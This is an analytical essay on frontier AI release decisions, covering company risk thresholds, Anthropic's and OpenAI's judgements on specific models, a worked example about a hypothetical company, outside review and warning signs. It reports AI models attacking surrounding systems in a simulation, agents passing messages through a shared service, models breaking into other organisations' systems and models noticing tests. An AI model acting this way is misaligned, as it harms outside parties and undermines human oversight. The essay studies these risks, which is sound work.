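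This could well be true, but any developer can make the same argument about its competitors. As partial protection, Anthropic requires more approvals when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must agree, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small.

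OpenAI also starts from capability thresholds, which it calls High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which sets a qualitative limit on the remaining risk. The framework also takes marginal risk into account. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and sorts risks into tiers under the same four headings as the EU Code.

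The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Before the external release of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a detailed argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the underlying model did not reach two important thresholds.

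The first was the higher threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic had expert teams work with the model for 16 hours on demanding projects. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, though it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only superficially relevant.

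If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, they worked about 7.5 times as fast as they could have without the model. This large benefit nearly doubled between two models released weeks apart, so Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on the model's poor judgement, which the feasibility scores reflect. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have changed the decision. A developer could answer this in advance, for instance by assuming the model has crossed the threshold if any report scores 6 or more.

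Anthropic's conclusion that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research is more contentious, and Mowshowitz objects to it. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The testing nonprofit METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

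Part of this dispute may come from the definition. Anthropic changed it in July so that a speed-up from AI doesn't count if other factors have slowed progress enough to cancel it out. The company might therefore accept METR's estimate and still say that the overall pace hasn't doubled. It admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", but the threshold still deserves extra scrutiny because Anthropic revised it four months before a close decision.

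### OpenAI's delay of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

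The Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, was the other reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The delays and the computing power spent on monitoring are better evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously than a statement would be.

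On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In one test, it found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI nonetheless decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It planned to release Astra soon, with a small group getting the model's most advanced cyber abilities first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

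OpenAI gave two main figures for the improvement:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with Sol's usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

The first figure can understate the risk because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). The model's refusals are one layer of protection and account monitoring is another, but OpenAI didn't publish a combined figure for all the layers. The second result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

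OpenAI had a commercial reason to find the safeguards sufficient. Forlini notes that the company sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. But OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate security work.

Anthropic released a model it judged to be below its thresholds, while OpenAI cleared for release a model above its highest threshold. Both companies therefore use thresholds to determine which safeguards and arguments a model needs, rather than whether it can be released.

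### Hold, defenders first, or release?

Suppose Pellworth decided before testing that it would accept at most 6 added successes a year. Its three options are to hold Auger back, to give software owners two months of early access before a general release, or to release Auger with safeguards straight away.

| Option | Added successes a year if safeguards block 60% | If they block 30% | Cost to Pellworth |
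|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | About $1 million a month in lost sales |
| Defenders first, then release with safeguards | 3.2 | 5.6 | About $2 million |
| Release with safeguards now | 5 | 8.75 | None |

At 60%, both kinds of release meet the limit. Pellworth should release to defenders first, because that would prevent 1.8 successful attacks a year, saving the victims about $25 million, for about $2 million in lost sales.

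At 30%, an immediate release is out of the question. Letting defenders go first still meets the limit, but only if software owners repair as many flaws as Pellworth expects. If they repaired half as many, Auger would add 7.2 successes a year. Pellworth should therefore give defenders access now, and postpone the general release until its safeguards are better. (If they blocked 60%, Auger would add only 4.1, even with the slower repairs.)

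The same option would fail the absolute limit of 15 successes a year, because its 5.6 added successes would bring the total to 15.6. If Pellworth hadn't chosen its rule beforehand, it could now pick whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

The company also has to know which column applies. An immediate release meets the limit only if the safeguards block at least 52% of added successes. Suppose Pellworth hires testers to make 20 realistic attempts to misuse Auger, and the safeguards stop 12, or 60%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Pellworth would need about 200 attempts, with 120 stopped, to put the whole range above 52%. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers.

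Holding Auger back would lose sales and leave defenders without it, and a rival might release a similar model anyway. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, the model's system card said the findings would inform later releases, so the delay gave the company evidence as well as safety.

These figures cover only criminal misuse. The agent can also stop a water pump by accident, so Pellworth should make a separate decision about releasing it. Pellworth could release the online interface but withhold the agent from any customer that hasn't confirmed the assumptions in the scope statement.

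### Who can check the assessor

Pellworth's own staff produced all these estimates. An outsider could check them, but how much depends on what the outsider may see:

| Reviewer | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute, such as the UK's AISI | The model before release, and sometimes secret intelligence about attackers | The developer has to agree to give access |
| US agencies, under the 2026 executive order | The model for up to 30 days, with classified tests | The tests cover only cyber abilities, and the framework is unpublished |
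| An outside evaluator with temporary access | The model, plus whatever the company chooses to share | Little view of how the company uses the model internally |
| An evaluator embedded in the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | The company could withdraw the access |
| A reader of published reports | Only what the company publishes | No way to check what it left out |

An outside review depends on the access the developer gives the reviewer. To assess Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to test the model itself. METR did the work unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

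Readers can easily overestimate what such a review establishes. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but it formed that view by 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, using an early version of the model. METR refers readers to a later assessment that used much more internal information.

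Outside reviewers can contribute without special access. MCNAIR, an independent reviewer, examined Anthropic's biology decision on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence and pointed out how much the decision depended on tests that need human participants. Such tests are slow to repeat, which matters if a company releases a new model every few weeks.

The US framework has the opposite problem, because officials can see the model but outsiders can't see the officials' reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists suggests adding government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as separate assessors so that the NSA doesn't judge models alone against its own standard. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. An extra assessor would take more time, but the delay seems worthwhile for a second opinion on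 a secret test.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, goes further and proposes that independent evaluators work continuously inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. The chief executives of leading AI companies have already committed to hosting such assessments.

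An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June might have heard that agents were using a shared service as a message board, which someone testing a finished model from outside could not have learned. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may adopt the staff's assumptions or soften their criticism to keep their access. A published contract would reduce this risk if it let evaluators report without the company's approval and required the company to explain any decision to end their access early.

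Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review by people with no financial interest in the company, who are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. A review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't assess the risk. Anthropic's judgement about the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputes, therefore helps determine whether anyone has to check that judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August risk report.

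### Microsoft's call for mandatory testing

In December 2026, Microsoft proposed requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. It argued that these models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive information that companies lack. Companies and independent evaluators would continue their own tests, and the results would determine which safeguards a model needs and whether it may be released.

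The general arguments for voluntary review also apply here, including the danger that early rules will entrench bad tests. Microsoft's version addresses some of them by covering only the most advanced models and building on methods the industry already uses, but three difficulties remain.

The first problem is capacity. METR published summaries for three Anthropic models in the 69 days between 1 September and 9 November. If each had needed a 30-day government test, this one company's models would have required 90 days of testing. Officials would need several teams, or would have to treat some new models as minor updates.

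A test before release also can't prevent accidents during development. Microsoft separately proposes limits on autonomous AI research, but these wouldn't cover an ordinary cyber test with a faulty network. A government test without safeguards could also cause an accident, as the one at AISI nearly did.

Even with a test result, officials would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept. The best argument for making the process mandatory is that a legislature can at least debate that question openly. Microsoft's proposal would be stronger if it required developers to submit a written risk assessment with the model and officials to respond to it by a fixed date.

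### When to assess again

A release decision depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Pellworth should also link each of its main assumptions to an event that would undermine it:

| Event | What to estimate again | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool, such as access to billing systems | Hazards and scope | Before anyone switches the tool on |
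| A new kind of customer gets access, or somebody steals the weights | Number of attackers, and people affected | Before access begins, or at once after a theft |
| Pellworth loosens a safeguard | Share of added successes blocked | Before the change |
| An incident or near miss occurs, at Pellworth or elsewhere | The step in the risk model that failed | Within a week |
| A rival releases a stronger model | The baseline, and combinations of the two models | Within a month |
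| Nothing happens | Everything | Every six months |

A change to a safeguard is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, to stop it refusing harmless requests, but continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the risk rose. If a filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them dangerous, an 85% cut would leave 150 blocked, which could include all 50 dangerous requests or only a few. The developer needs to test the new filter on dangerous requests before switching to it.

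A rival's release can lower Auger's marginal risk while raising the overall risk. If a new free model found 60 of the 100 planted flaws, Auger's advantage would fall from 25 flaws to 5. But attackers could now combine Auger with this stronger model, so Pellworth should test the two together before relaxing any safeguards.

Assessments can also go out of date before publication. The August risk report covered Anthropic's models and activities as of 15 July. Nine days later, the company discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its policy allows a report to include later events but doesn't commit the company to covering them fully. A serious incident between the cut-off date and publication should always be a reason to reopen the analysis.

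### Comparing forecasts with results

Pellworth can't learn from its forecasts unless it writes them down before the results arrive. For each one, it should record the date, the range, who made it and what result would show it was wrong. It also needs to forecast things it can observe, such as the number of successful attacks in which investigators find that somebody used Auger, because nobody can count the attacks that wouldn't have happened without it.

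Suppose Pellworth expects 4 such attacks in the first six months if its safeguards block 60%, and 7 if they block 30%. Investigators then find 8. If attacks happen independently, the chance of exactly 8 is about 3% when the expected number is 4, and 13% when it is 7. If Pellworth had thought the two block rates equally likely, it should now put the chance of the lower one at about 81%:

0.13 / (0.13 + 0.03) ≈ 0.81

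Pellworth could act before it was certain, for example by restricting new accounts while it tested the safeguards again. Investigators will miss some attacks, so the true number is probably higher than the count. A low count would be weaker evidence than a high one, because it could occur either if the safeguards work or if nobody is looking for attacks.

The record should also cover the company's own conduct. Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short of its policy in the first year. It finished one set of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second failing matters more because weak tests can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that neither had much effect on safety, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The extension may have been sensible, but a company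 that changes a rule it has just broken should disclose both the breach and the change, as Anthropic did.

### Signs that the decision came first

A company can follow every step above and still write its assessment to justify a release it has already decided on. A reviewer should be suspicious if:

- The company had announced a launch date or signed contracts before the assessment began, and the assessment never mentions delay as an option.
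- The limit first appears in the same document as the result, or the company changed it shortly beforehand without explaining why.
- Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the release.
- The argument switches from absolute to marginal risk at the point where the absolute risk looks high.
- The estimate gives full credit to safeguards that nobody has tried to defeat.
- Every uncertain figure errs in the same direction, or the ranges from the analysis are missing from the summary.
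- Outside reviewers had only a few days, or the company published their praise and left out their objections.

Any one of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation. A small company might have announced a release date because it needed the money, and then carried out an honest assessment. If several signs appear together, the reviewer should ask for the dated drafts and compare the numbers. If Pellworth's share of blocked attacks rose from 30% to 60% between two drafts, there should be a new test result from the days in between.

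The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight separate claims and then lists four ways the analysis could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. This structure is worth copying because a critic can dispute one claim without rejecting the whole report. The section also contains a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but cannot replace an independent reader, since the report assesses Claude models.
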